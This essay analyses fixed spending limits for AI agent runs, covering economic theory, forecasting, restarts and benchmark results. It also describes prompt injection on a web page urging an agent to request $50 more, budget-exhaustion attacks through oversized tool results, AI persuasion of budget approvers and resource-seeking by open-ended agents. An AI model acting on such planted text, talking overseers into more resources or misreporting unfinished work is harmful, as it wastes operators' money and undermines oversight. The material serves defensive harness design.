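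Having no cap can be best if there is no upper bound on what a task might deserve. This is true in one example from Amador and colleagues, where very large needs are fairly common. With the same 25 percent bias, full freedom is best in that example if, among tasks that deserve at least a given amount, more than one in 32 deserves at least twice as much. This is a good reason to set generous limits for research or debugging tasks with unpredictable costs. But the model assumes that extra spending always brings some benefit and that people overspend by a steady proportion. Neither is true of an agent stuck in a retry loop, so the example doesn't justify leaving an unattended run without a limit.

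### Escape clauses

The company's problem would be easier if it could check how much a task needed. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) study a costly audit that reveals the true need. Auditing everyone is never best, however little an audit costs. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause, which lets people spend freely up to the cap or request an audit and receive the amount their need justifies.

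Many organisations already work this way. A division manager can ask headquarters for a larger budget by documenting the project. Since 2010, Germany's fiscal rule has allowed exceptions for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, but parliament must approve each exception and a plan for paying down the extra debt.

This is a serious argument against fixed budgets, which allow no such exception during a run. How strong it is depends on the cost of the audit. Approving the extra $5 in the earlier example gains $4, so if an engineer's time costs $60 an hour, an audit longer than four minutes costs more than it can gain. If the amounts in the example were a hundred times larger, the increase would gain $400, easily justifying an hour's audit at $60. A fixed budget therefore makes more sense for many small runs than for a few expensive ones.

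The audit also has to be accurate, and Halac and Yared assume it always is. An engineer who runs the agent's code and checks the results comes reasonably close to that. An engineer who only reads the agent's summary of its progress is relying on the same agent that is requesting a larger budget.

When audits are more expensive, it may be best to audit only people with moderate needs. But that rule sometimes requires the funder to approve an amount it knows is wrong, which it may later refuse to do. If the funder can't commit to the rule in advance, Halac and Yared find that the cap with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

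### Whom the lock binds

A lock that nobody can open during the run removes three ways of getting an increase:

- The operator can't decide near the end that another $5 is worth paying.
- The agent, or a colleague who wants its results, can't persuade an approver.
- An outsider who plants instructions in material the agent reads can't use the agent to obtain more money.

Persuasion matters because a language model can take just seconds to write a long, confident case for continuing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people in almost 19,000 text conversations. On political issues, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by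 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems averaged 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. When the researchers limited them to about 55 words and delayed each reply by a minute and a half, the systems only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a speaker had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate.

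These results don't show that an agent could talk an engineer into a larger budget, because the participants were strangers in an online study and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. An engineer can check the agent's work, and an ordinary agent has no instruction to obtain more money. The effects on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but that is too slow to help someone who has to decide on a request the same day. If a company allows increases, Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest asking for a short form with a few verifiable figures instead of a conversation with the agent.

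No published study seems to have tested how often agents ask for larger budgets or how often people agree. The closest, *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether five leading agents could predict how much more they would need and warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were only somewhat better at this (correlation about 0.35), so an agent could honestly request more based on a poor estimate. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many optional questions agents may ask the user, and the system refuses any beyond that limit. A similar cap could apply to budget requests, although the experiment concerned requests for information.

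Planted instructions are the clearest case for a limit that cannot be raised. Suppose a web page tells an agent to keep researching and to report that it needs another $50. If an approver can grant the request, the attacker may get that money spent. If the approver is a language model that reads the agent's message, the planted text may influence it too. With a fixed budget, the attacker can waste only what is left of the original amount.

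### Bounded tasks

Some AI safety researchers see fixed limits as a way to prevent agents from seeking power, as well as to control costs. Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, contrasts two ways of organising advanced AI. In one, a single agent has its own goals, makes plans that people may not be able to read, and carries them out. In the other, which he calls an open agency, several models propose plans, independent evaluators compare them, and people help choose one. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget.

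An agent with an open-ended goal can always find a use for more resources, which could motivate secret plans to acquire them. Drexler proposes instead giving agents bounded tasks, which include limits on time and money. An agent booking a trip, for example, needs enough money to make the reservations and has no use for more once it has made them.

If an agent can get a larger budget by asking, then asking is a useful step towards almost any goal, including one that is supposed to be bounded. When the budget is locked during a run, a request for more money has to go into the next plan, where evaluators can compare it with cheaper alternatives before any money is spent. In the $9 example, they would see an $11 plan and reject it.

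A reader commenting on *the open agency model* objected that Drexler's contrast is unfair because a single agent could have time and budget limits too. The objection is right about the limits, since a harness can enforce the same $5 limit on either design. The open agency adds separate people and models to set the limit and judge the plan. Drexler's essay is a proposal and includes no experiment showing that bounded tasks make agents less inclined to seek power. A budget also restricts only what an agent can use, so it would not remove a harmful goal.

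### Changing the limit between runs

A fixed budget binds the operator only until the run ends. If the $9 task stops at $6 and the harness has saved the work, the operator can finish it in a second run with a $5 limit. As before, the operator would be spending $5 to get $9 of value. Employees who expect a second run have nearly as much reason to submit expensive tasks as they would if the operator could raise the limit. The break does give the operator time to inspect the work, and a company can require someone else to approve the second run.

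A company could also refuse such runs to build a reputation for firmness. Maskin suggests that a bank with a reputation for toughness might discourage slow projects, but notes that the models assume, without explaining why, that reputation fails. A company that launches hundreds of similar runs is more likely to build this reputation than one that launches a few, because employees see more refusals and each refusal can influence more later tasks.

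Governments face a similar problem when a fiscal rule binds them this year but they can rewrite it for the next. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) compares a rule chosen once for all future years with one chosen afresh each year. If this year's needs don't help predict next year's, the two rules are the same and the government loses nothing by being able to rewrite the rule, but the two differ if high needs tend to persist.

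Surprisingly, the rule chosen once then loosens the limit after a year of high spending. A government that overspends when its needs are low will probably have low needs again next year, and a loose limit would tempt it to waste even more. If it cares about that future waste, the prospect of a looser limit discourages it from overspending now. This wouldn't work on an employee who spends the company's money, because the employee would see a looser limit as a reward.

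The yearly rule is easier to apply to agents. It sets a debt limit based on current debt and the previous year's needs, much as an operator might set the next run's budget based on what the last one spent. But the operator sees only that spending, which may be more than the run needed. If every run that uses its whole budget gets a larger one next time, an agent can still get an increase by spending everything, even though nobody can raise the limit during a run.

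## What is lost when a task is stopped at its limit

In the $9 example, the stopped run costs the company only the $6 it has already spent. Other stops do more damage. Suppose a clinic gives an agent $5 to move 40 patients' appointments to another day. For each patient the agent changes the calendar and then sends an email, and the money runs out just after the twentieth calendar change. The clinic loses in four ways:

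- It has spent $5.
- It still has 20 appointments to move.
- One patient has a new appointment and doesn't know about it.
- If the run stopped at one in the morning, nobody may notice until nine.

How much the unfinished work matters depends on whether the finished part is useful by itself. For example, a clinic might want 40 patients moved to another day, and the task might stop after 20. The clinic has half of what it wanted if the aim was a quieter day, but almost nothing if it planned to close, because it must still open for the other 20.

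The half-made change is the most dangerous loss because the budget doesn't limit the harm it can do. Missing an urgent appointment harms a patient far more than losing $5 would. In this respect, the clinic would have been better off if the run had stopped one step earlier.

### Stops that undo themselves

Some systems undo an unfinished task so that no changes are left half made. Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of accounts and small programs. Anyone who sends a transaction to run one of these programs sets a limit on the computation, counted in units called gas, and pays for the gas used. If the transaction runs out of gas, the network reverses its changes, and the sender loses the fee and the time spent.

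This works because all the changes are in a record the network controls. Agents also act on other people's systems, and Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that the effects of these actions may be hard or impossible to undo. The clinic could restore its calendar from a copy, but it can't take back the 19 emails. Restoring only the calendar would make things worse, since 19 patients would have emails about appointments that no longer exist.

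A run can also pass through a bad state before it reaches a good one. *BizAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on long business-banking tasks. In four runs with the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent let a customer's cash fall below a required reserve and restored it later. If a limit had stopped one of these runs before the agent restored the cash, the balance would have stayed below the reserve.

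### How much limits reduce success

Ye and Tan compared limited and unlimited agents on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, average token use fell by 90 percent, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, a difference of five problems. This could be chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of this size.

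The token limit probably contributed little to either change. The limited runs used only 7 percent of their 50,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,200, so few if any can have reached the limit. The "unlimited" agents could take six rounds instead of three, and only the limited agents received instructions about their budget, so the experiment measures the combined effect of fewer rounds, budget instructions and a token limit.

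Such a combination can even help an agent finish a task. In a smaller experiment by Ye and Tan, one agent without a limit kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the version with a limit finished the same task.

Microsoft's trials of TokenOps are also hard to interpret. With TokenOps, 26 of 27 runs finished within their limit, compared with 18 of 27 without any controls. Nothing stopped the other nine uncontrolled runs at the limit, so some may have finished their work after exceeding it.

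Much of the improvement probably came from the steps TokenOps takes before it stops a run, because a limit by itself can't make a run finish sooner. At about 80 percent of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer from what it has. But Microsoft reports no results for a limit without these steps. TokenOps also doesn't check whether an answer is right, so some of the 26 runs may have finished within the limit but with worse answers.

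In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B short programs with a bug in each. The model could submit several fixes, and after each one it was told how many hidden tests had passed. They ran 136 of these tasks four times with a limit of about 1,500 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts, and four times without it. The model fixed 53.5 percent with the limit and 73.5 percent without it. It didn't know about the limit and had the same instructions in both conditions, so the limit caused the 20-point loss.

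The limit also cut token use from 13,720 to 1,179 per solved task. Most of the reduction came from runs that were failing anyway. Without the limit, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they hit a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these must account for most of the tokens. Removing the limit added 20 solved tasks per hundred runs and used about 47,000 more tokens for each one.

A slightly looser limit would probably have kept more of the successes while still stopping the hopeless runs. On a separate set of 18 tasks, the success rate was 63.0 percent with a budget for one attempt, 70.8 percent with two and 82.4 percent with four. In a small test with a weaker model, 11.1 percent of runs succeeded without a limit and none with one.

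### Limits on longer tasks

Programs this short need only a few model calls. *Odysseys* (2026) tests agents on long web-browsing tasks, and *DeskCraft* (2026) tests them on professional desktop software. The table compares their results with those from *BizAgentBench*, which sets each limit as a multiple of the number of tool calls in a reference solution.

| Tasks and model | Limit | Success rate |
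|---|---|---|
| Web browsing, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 steps | 44.5% |
| | 150 steps | 59.5% |
| | 200 steps | 76.5% |
| Desktop software, Kimi K2.6 | 25 steps | 17.0% |
| | 100 steps | 34.3% |
| Business banking, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.2 × reference | 0.7% |
| | 1.5 × reference | 6.7% |
| | 2 × reference | 26.7% |
| | No limit | 43.3% |

The same limit can be far too tight for one kind of work and generous for another. With a limit of 100 steps, the web agent loses at least 32 percentage points. The desktop agent loses very little, since it completed only 13 more tasks after step 100 and none after step 200.

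The desktop and banking figures come from runs without these limits, so the agents had no reason to economise. The figures count a task only if the agent finished it within the limit. An agent that knew about the limit and adapted well to it might have lost less.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used the same approach for token budgets between 10,000 and 5 million, in tests that included cybersecurity tasks. The success rate rose much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens. One model often reached its limit, but on one set of tasks a much larger budget barely helped it.

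An agent can also reach a limit because it makes more calls than it needs. The reference solutions in *BizAgentBench* average 112 tool calls, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 191. It carried out about as many banking operations as the reference solutions but made far more database queries and document searches. GLM-5.3-Flash had the same success rate with 118 calls, so switching models could let many tasks finish without a larger budget.

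Which model does better may also depend on what the limit counts. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), another test of computer use, GPT-5.5 completed about 14 percent of tasks with roughly 37,000 output tokens per task. The Claude models did much worse with that many tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, 20.6 percent, and used the most tokens, but it needed only about 103 turns because it often took several actions in one turn. A tight token limit would favour GPT-5.5, and Claude would do better under a limit on turns.

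Tools can waste a budget too. *Aegis* (2025) gave agents 20 turns and 20,000 tokens for tasks that its developers had confirmed were solvable within those limits. Running out of turns or tokens still caused 45 percent of the failures in retail tasks and 83 percent of those in tasks with customer records. In one case, a tool returned more than 200 records, and the agent had to write them out as input for the next tool. Letting the second tool read the records directly would have saved the tokens spent on copying them.

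### Running out with nothing to show

The worst result is a run that uses its whole budget and leaves nothing usable. *Agent in a Bottle* gave agents 5 million tokens to answer the same question about millions of items, such as whether a product matched a shopper's search. The limit stopped 21 of the 60 runs, and eight of those hadn't produced the required answer file.

The developers then repeated all 21 runs without enforcing the limit. Claude Opus 5's average score for recognising AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance. But most weak results had other causes. Originally, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved by answering questions one at a time, and with the repeats, that number fell only to 47. One agent, for example, saw the first 49 lines of its input, assumed that was the whole file and finished with nearly all its budget unused.

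Some of the web agents in *Odysseys* gathered plenty of information but never wrote the document the user had asked for. A harness can reduce this risk by requiring a rough but complete version early. The agent can then use the rest of its budget to improve it, and if the run is stopped, the user still has the latest complete version.

### Keeping enough to stop cleanly

White's Telescript shopping agent kept 10 percent of its allowance for the journey home. A harness can similarly keep a closing reserve, which the agent may use only to finish or cancel what it has started, save its work and write a report. If the reserve is *R*, the harness sends an ordinary call only if

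*S* + *H* + *w* ≤ *B* − *R*,

where, as before, *B* is the budget, *S* is past spending, *H* is the total of open reservations and *w* is the highest possible cost of the call. Closing calls can use the full budget *B*. When the harness first refuses an ordinary call, it tells the agent to close and removes every tool that the closing steps don't need.

The reserve has to cover calls at the end of the run, when the transcript is longest. With a 60,000-token transcript at $5 per million and a reply of up to 4,000 tokens at $25 per million, a single closing call could cost 40 cents. If the harness already has a 5,000-token summary, sending that instead of the transcript would reduce the cost to 12.5 cents. Ordinary software can save files and cancel open requests without calling the model.

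Saving checkpoints, from which another run can continue, reduces lost work. If the clinic's harness saves one after each patient, a stop loses at most the work on one patient. The checkpoint must also record which outside actions succeeded, because the files don't show whether an email went out.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, like Agent libOS, may not simply repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. It first checks trusted records and retries the action only if they show that it never happened. Without this rule, a second run at the clinic might email some patients twice.

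The agent should also do reversible work first, for example by drafting an email before it changes the calendar. It should start work on a patient only if it can afford to finish. If each patient needs two calls at up to 5 cents per call, the harness should check that at least 10 cents remain beyond the closing reserve before the agent starts the next patient.

The agent could instead prepare all 40 changes and leave ordinary software to apply them at the end. This is safer if the clinic wants to move either everyone or nobody. But if the agent is stopped during preparation, no patients are moved, so finishing one patient at a time is better when partial progress is useful.

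### Telling the agent what remains

An agent that can track its remaining budget could wrap up its work before it reaches the limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown for this purpose. The developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens, and Claude sees how many remain as it works. The aim is for Claude to summarise its findings or report its progress before the budget runs out. The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it.

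The token countdown can differ greatly from the bill because it counts each piece of text once, while the bill includes the whole transcript at every call. In Anthropic's example of three requests, the countdown falls by 19,000 tokens, but the requests and replies total about 36,000. The gap widens as a run gets longer, so a dollar limit could stop a run while the countdown still shows plenty left. The operator can avoid this by setting the countdown low enough to run out first.

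The evidence is mixed on whether telling a model its budget helps. When Nabi and colleagues told the model about its limit, the success rate rose from 53.5 to 57.9 percent, but an unrelated sentence of similar length, which said that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations, raised it to 60.7 percent. Showing the remaining budget at every turn did no better than a neutral message (58.0 against 58.7 percent), so in both comparisons knowing the budget seems to have added nothing.

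A model with enough tokens for only one or two attempts has little to plan. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) studied search agents with much more freedom. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches whether its budget was 30 or 100, and that agents did better when they knew their budget. This suggests that budget information helps when an agent can choose between a quick answer and a deeper search, but it doesn't show that agents wrap up their work properly when little of their budget is left.

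Anthropic has seen some models wrap up too early when they believe they are close to their context limit, the most text they can take in at once. Developers call this context anxiety. *Lost in Context* found that leading models sometimes give up on problems they could solve, partly because they misjudge how many tokens they need. Showing a model how much of its budget remains might have the same effect.

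Other agents realise too late that they won't finish. In runs that eventually failed, the agents Lin and colleagues tested still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and they usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth. Stopping whenever an agent declared its task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A harness can stop early when an agent makes such a declaration, but shouldn't wait for one before it starts closing the run.

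An agent that is watching its budget can still misjudge how much of it a single action will use. In one of the *Agent in a Bottle* runs, a summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned keeping an eye on the budget. The agent then launched a script to label thousands of items with paid model calls, which soon used up the remaining tokens.

None of these experiments measured whether agents close to a limit report unfinished work as complete. Until someone tests this, the final report should list files and completed actions from the harness's records, alongside the agent's summary.

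### Attacks that use up the budget

A hard limit gives an attacker a new way to make a task fail. An attacker can use a web page or tool result to make the agent waste tokens until the budget runs out and the run stops. Without a limit, the same attack raises the operator's bill, but the task may still finish.

One large tool result may be enough to exhaust a task's budget. A 512-kilobyte result contains about 130,000 tokens if a token averages four bytes. At $5 per million tokens, that text costs about 65 cents every time the harness resends the transcript, so eight calls would cost more than $5.

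Chen and colleagues designed a system to contain such attacks. The operator divides the task into steps beforehand and defines how software checks that each one is complete. When a step becomes ready, the system gives it one allowance of tokens, based on normal runs. Retrying the step doesn't renew the allowance, so an attack on one step can't use the whole budget.

A separate recovery pool pays for further work on interrupted steps. The operator sets its size before the run, and nothing can refill it. With a $5 budget and 20 percent set aside, the ordinary steps share $4 and all recovery attempts share $1.

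Chen and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks such as airline bookings and retail orders. The table shows the strongest version of each attack on the Qwen3.8-Flash model, compared with an agent that followed the same steps without budgets.

| Attack | Change in tokens used | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in several tool results | −22.5% | −14 points |
| One very large tool result | −76.9% | −3 points |
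| Repeated false errors | −5.1% | +5 points |

The system worked well at limiting the tokens used by a very large result, but was much less useful against repeated errors. When the attack added extra text to several results, the system saved tokens partly because more tasks failed. When there was no attack, the success rate was 76 percent with or without the system.

Averaged over all strengths of each attack, 55 to 64 percent of tasks succeeded with the recovery pool, compared with 21 to 31 percent without it. Step allowances alone therefore limited the waste but still let the attacker stop most tasks. The recovery attempts used less than 40 percent of the pool on average.

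These results don't show that separate allowances work better than one fixed budget for the whole run, because the comparison agent had no budget. The design also needs reliable records and a clear way to tell when each step is complete, which refunds have but open-ended research usually doesn't. For research, a limit on the size of each tool result is more practical. TokenOps, for example, stores an oversized result outside the transcript and gives the agent a reference to it.

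## Forecasting a task's cost and choosing the limit

If a fixed budget is too low for the task, the operator can't raise it until the next run. The limit therefore depends on a forecast of the task's cost, and for most agent work, forecasts made before the run are poor.

### Forecasts before the run

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models from 2025 work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source programs. Each model attempted each fault four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The most expensive fault used about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest. Token use also differed between runs on the same fault, by up to 30 times. Typically, the most expensive of a model's four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

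Human judgement of difficulty is only a rough guide to token use. Experts' estimates of how long each fault would take a professional programmer to fix were modestly related to token use (a rank correlation of 0.32). About 7 percent of the faults rated under 15 minutes took more tokens to fix than the average fault rated over an hour.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to forecast their own token use. A model could inspect the code and run existing tests, but had to submit an estimate instead of a fix. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and most estimates were too low, so a limit set at the agent's own estimate would have stopped most runs. Forecasting cost GPT-5.2 less than 6 percent as much as the task itself, but it cost two older Claude models more than twice as much as the task.

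Agents are also poor at forecasting how long a task will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), the estimates they made before starting were wrong by a factor of five to ten, even for tasks they completed.

One reason is that a small mishap can add several calls, each of which resends the transcript. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, describe a run in which the open model Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long document. It had an answer after one call but couldn't create the answer file, because a blank one already existed. Replacing the file and checking the result took five more calls. If a run makes *n* calls and the first has *L* input tokens, the total is

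*T* = *nL* + *b*,

where *b* covers the replies and the growth of the transcript. Here *n* was 6, *L* was 129,714 and *b* was 9,181, so the run used 787,465 tokens. The forecast before the run was 526,384.

### Forecasts during the run

TokenCast is a forecasting program that Ouyang and colleagues trained on records of earlier runs. It forecasts without using a language model, first before the run and then again after each call. The table shows average errors for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified tasks, which used about 476,000 tokens per run on average. The first row shows the error from always guessing the median of past runs.

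| Forecast | Average error before the run | Average error during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 tokens | 130,000 tokens |
| Agent's own estimate | 152,000 tokens | 126,000 tokens |
| TokenCast | 144,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |

Before the run, TokenCast's error was 30 percent of average token use, only a fifth smaller than the error from guessing the median. Its error fell by 44 percent during the run, largely because fewer tokens were left to forecast, and was still 28 percent of those remaining tokens.

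Some kinds of work are much easier to forecast than others. For GPT-5.4, the error in TokenCast's forecast before the run was 4 percent on questions about long documents, presumably because the document accounts for most of the cost. On questions that required searching, it was 64 percent.

TokenCast also gives a range that should contain the actual cost 90 percent of the time. Ranges made before the run contained it 82 percent of the time, and ranges made during the run 91 percent. The agents' own ranges contained it only 53 percent of the time before the run and 77 percent during it.

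A fixed limit can't be raised when the forecast improves halfway through a run, but the harness can use the new forecast to stop early. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs under seven different limits, stopping each run as soon as TokenCast predicted it would exceed the limit. On average, this used 21 percent fewer tokens than letting runs continue until they hit the limit, and the same number of runs finished. The reduction was 35 percent at the lowest limit and 8 percent at the highest. They didn't check in the replay whether the completed runs had fixed the fault, and GPT-5.4 fixed only about two in five of these faults.

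### The cost of a finished task

Let *T* be what a run would cost without a limit, and let *B* be the limit. Ignoring overshoot, the chance that the limit stops the run is P(*T* > *B*). A stopped run costs *B* and any other run costs *T*, so the average cost of a run is E[min(*T*, *B*)].

Suppose the operator starts again from scratch after every stop, and each attempt is independent of the others. Finishing then takes 1/P(*T* ≤ *B*) attempts on average, and the expected cost of a finished task is

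E[min(*T*, *B*)] / P(*T* ≤ *B*).

For example, suppose 80 percent of runs cost $2, 15 percent cost $10 and 5 percent cost $60.

| Limit | Runs stopped | Average cost of a run | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20% | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| $10 | 5% | $3.60 | $3.79 |
| $60 | 0% | $6.10 | $6.10 |

The lowest limit is the cheapest here. A run that passes $2 has been unlucky, perhaps because the agent misread the problem early. Continuing would cost at least another $8, while a new attempt has an 80 percent chance of finishing for $2.

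### When the task itself is expensive

The result reverses if the cost depends on the task and doesn't vary from run to run. Suppose 80 percent of tasks always cost $2, 15 percent always cost $10 and 5 percent always cost $60. With a $2 limit, a fifth of the tasks never finish, and each retry of those tasks wastes another $2. An operator who needs every task finished has to set the limit at $60 and pay an average of $6.10 per task.

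If some tasks can stay unfinished, the best limit depends on what a finished task is worth. In a set of 100 tasks, raising the limit from $2 to $10 costs an extra $8 on each of 20 tasks, or $160 in total, and finishes 15 of them, at $10.67 each. Raising it from $10 to $60 costs another $250 and finishes the last five, at $50 each. With one attempt per task, the $10 limit is best when a finished task is worth between $10.67 and $50.

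The best way to spend $10 also differs between the two cases. If cost varies by luck from run to run, up to five attempts at $2 each leave only 0.03 percent of tasks unfinished, compared with 5 percent for a single $10 run. If the task itself determines the cost, the five attempts leave 20 percent unfinished, while the single run leaves 5 percent.

Most real work falls between these extremes. Suppose a run of task *j* costs *m*ⱼ on average and finishes within the limit with probability *p*ⱼ. If every task is retried until it finishes, the expected cost per task is the average of *m*ⱼ/*p*ⱼ over all tasks. Dividing the average cost of all runs by the share that finish usually gives too low a figure. For example, suppose every run costs $2, half the tasks finish in 90 percent of runs, and the other half finish in 10 percent. This division gives $4 per finished task, but the true average is $11.11.

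For coding agents, the number of tokens a run uses seems to depend mostly on the task. In Bai and colleagues' data, repeated runs of the same task typically differed by a factor of two, while the averages for different tasks were up to 7 million tokens apart. An operator can check whether this holds for other work by running a sample of tasks several times each and comparing the variation within tasks with the variation between them.

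### The theory of restarts

Computer scientists studied how to choose such a limit long before language models existed. Some programs make random choices and always give a correct answer if they finish, but their running time is unpredictable. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out when to stop such a program and start it again. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) restates and extends their results.

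If the operator knows the probability of each running time, the best plan is to use the same cutoff for every attempt, the *B* that minimises the formula above. The attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success at a given cutoff, and the best cutoff stays the same.

Restarting a program can save a lot of time. If a program has a 1 percent chance of finishing in one second and otherwise runs forever, restarting it after each second produces an answer in 100 seconds on average. But if the running time is equally likely to fall anywhere between two values, restarting doesn't help.

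When the operator doesn't know the likely running times, doubling the cutoff after each failure seems sensible but can work very badly. With the same program, 20 attempts would take up to 12 days and still have an 82 percent chance of failing. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed these cutoffs instead:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, …

To continue, the operator repeats all the cutoffs so far and then adds a new one, here 8, that is twice as long as the longest. The sequence keeps returning to short attempts, so each length gets about the same total time. If the best cutoff would take an expected time *t*, this sequence takes at most a constant multiple of *t* log *t*. No other plan made without knowing the likely running times can guarantee a substantially better result. However, *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) points out that the sequence can still be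 slower than never restarting.

The theory also ignores the extra work of restarting, since a new agent has to read the files again. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) used recorded coding runs to test rules that stopped some runs after 20,000 tokens and gave the rest of the budget to a fresh attempt. Some rules stopped the runs that looked likely to fail, and others chose runs at random. In 216 of 224 versions of the test, restarting solved fewer tasks at a higher average cost than letting the original run continue.

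Restarts work better if the new run can use information from the stopped one. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), starting from scratch after a predicted failure raised the success rate of the open model Qwen3.6-27B only from 66.6 to 66.8 percent. A method that carried information over raised it to 71.8 percent.

For coding agents, these results favour a limit high enough for one complete attempt over a low limit with many retries. Unlimited retries would also let the operator bypass the budget.

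### Limits from past runs

Anthropic recommends setting its advisory task budgets by first running a representative sample of tasks without a budget and recording how many tokens each one uses. Developers can then start from the 99th percentile, the amount that 99 percent of the tasks stay within, and test higher and lower figures. A hard limit set at the 99th percentile would stop about one run in a hundred if new tasks resemble the sampled ones. In the three-cost example, the 99th percentile is $60, while the 95th is only $10.

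Estimating such a high percentile takes many runs. Suppose an operator has records of *n* similar runs and sets the limit at the cost of the most expensive one. The chance that the next run exceeds it is at most 1/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely to be the most expensive. This bound is about 5 percent with 20 past runs and 1 percent with 99.

The records also have to come from runs with no limit or a very high one. If a $10 limit stopped a run, the operator can't tell whether finishing would have cost $11 or $100.

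When retries are independent, a ratio can help compare percentiles. Let *Q*(*q*) be the cost that a share *q* of runs stay within. If the limit is *Q*(*q*), each attempt costs at most *Q*(*q*) and finishing takes 1/*q* attempts on average, so a finished task costs at most *Q*(*q*)/*q* on average. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) shows that the percentile with the lowest ratio comes within a constant factor of the best possible restart plan. In the three-cost example, the ratio is $2.50 at the 80th percentile and $10.53 at the 95th.

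Ouyang and colleagues' replay shows how limits at different percentiles perform on real coding work. The table's last column is the average use per run divided by the share of runs that finished.

| Percentile | Limit (tokens) | Average use per run | Runs that reached their end | Tokens per completed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30th | 174,000 | 154,700 | 30.2% | 512,000 |
| 50th | 234,000 | 190,700 | 50.0% | 381,000 |
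| 70th | 357,000 | 237,400 | 69.8% | 340,000 |
| 90th | 604,000 | 280,700 | 89.9% | 312,000 |

Here the higher limits are better value, unlike in the three-cost example with independent retries. Removing the limit would reduce the last figure further only if the tenth of runs that used the most tokens averaged less than about 916,000. With retries, the low limits would probably do even worse than in the table, because the figures combine 144 tasks and many of the stopped runs were probably on hard tasks that would reach the limit again.

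A high limit also lets a model use more tokens on tasks it fails. Bai and colleagues found that the models generally used more tokens on the 100 faults that none of them could fix than on the 230 that all of them fixed. For the open model Kimi-K2, the difference was about 2 million tokens. When a model attempted the same fault four times, its accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

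An operator who can check the results should therefore calculate the percentile from successful runs only. The denominator in the cost formula then becomes the chance that a run finishes within the limit and succeeds.

A company whose agents do several kinds of work should set a separate limit for each kind, since one shared limit would be too loose for simple tasks or too tight for hard ones. If it can't tell the kinds apart in advance, it may have to use one plan for all. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) gives methods for choosing a single restart schedule for problems whose running times differ, including ways to learn one from past data.

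### A short trial first

When a task consists of many similar items, the operator can try a few before setting the limit. Suppose an agent has to process 400 records, and a trial on ten random ones costs an average of 5 cents each, with a standard deviation of 3 cents. The full batch should cost about $20. For *N* records, a trial of *k* and a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the forecast is roughly

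*Ns*√(1/*k* + 1/*N*),

which is $3.84 here. Adding two standard errors gives a limit of about $28.

A small trial can easily miss rare, expensive items. If 5 percent of the records cost far more than the rest, a random sample of ten has a 60 percent chance of including none of them.

Multiplying up from a trial is also accurate only if the agent starts each item with a fresh transcript. If it keeps one growing transcript, 40 steps can use about 15 times as many input tokens as ten steps, instead of four times as many.

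For a task that doesn't divide into items, the operator could watch the first few steps. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) found that an agent's eventual failure can be predicted from the model's internal activity within the first few rounds, when simple measures of its behaviour are less informative. But customers of closed models can't see this activity, so they may learn little from a short trial.

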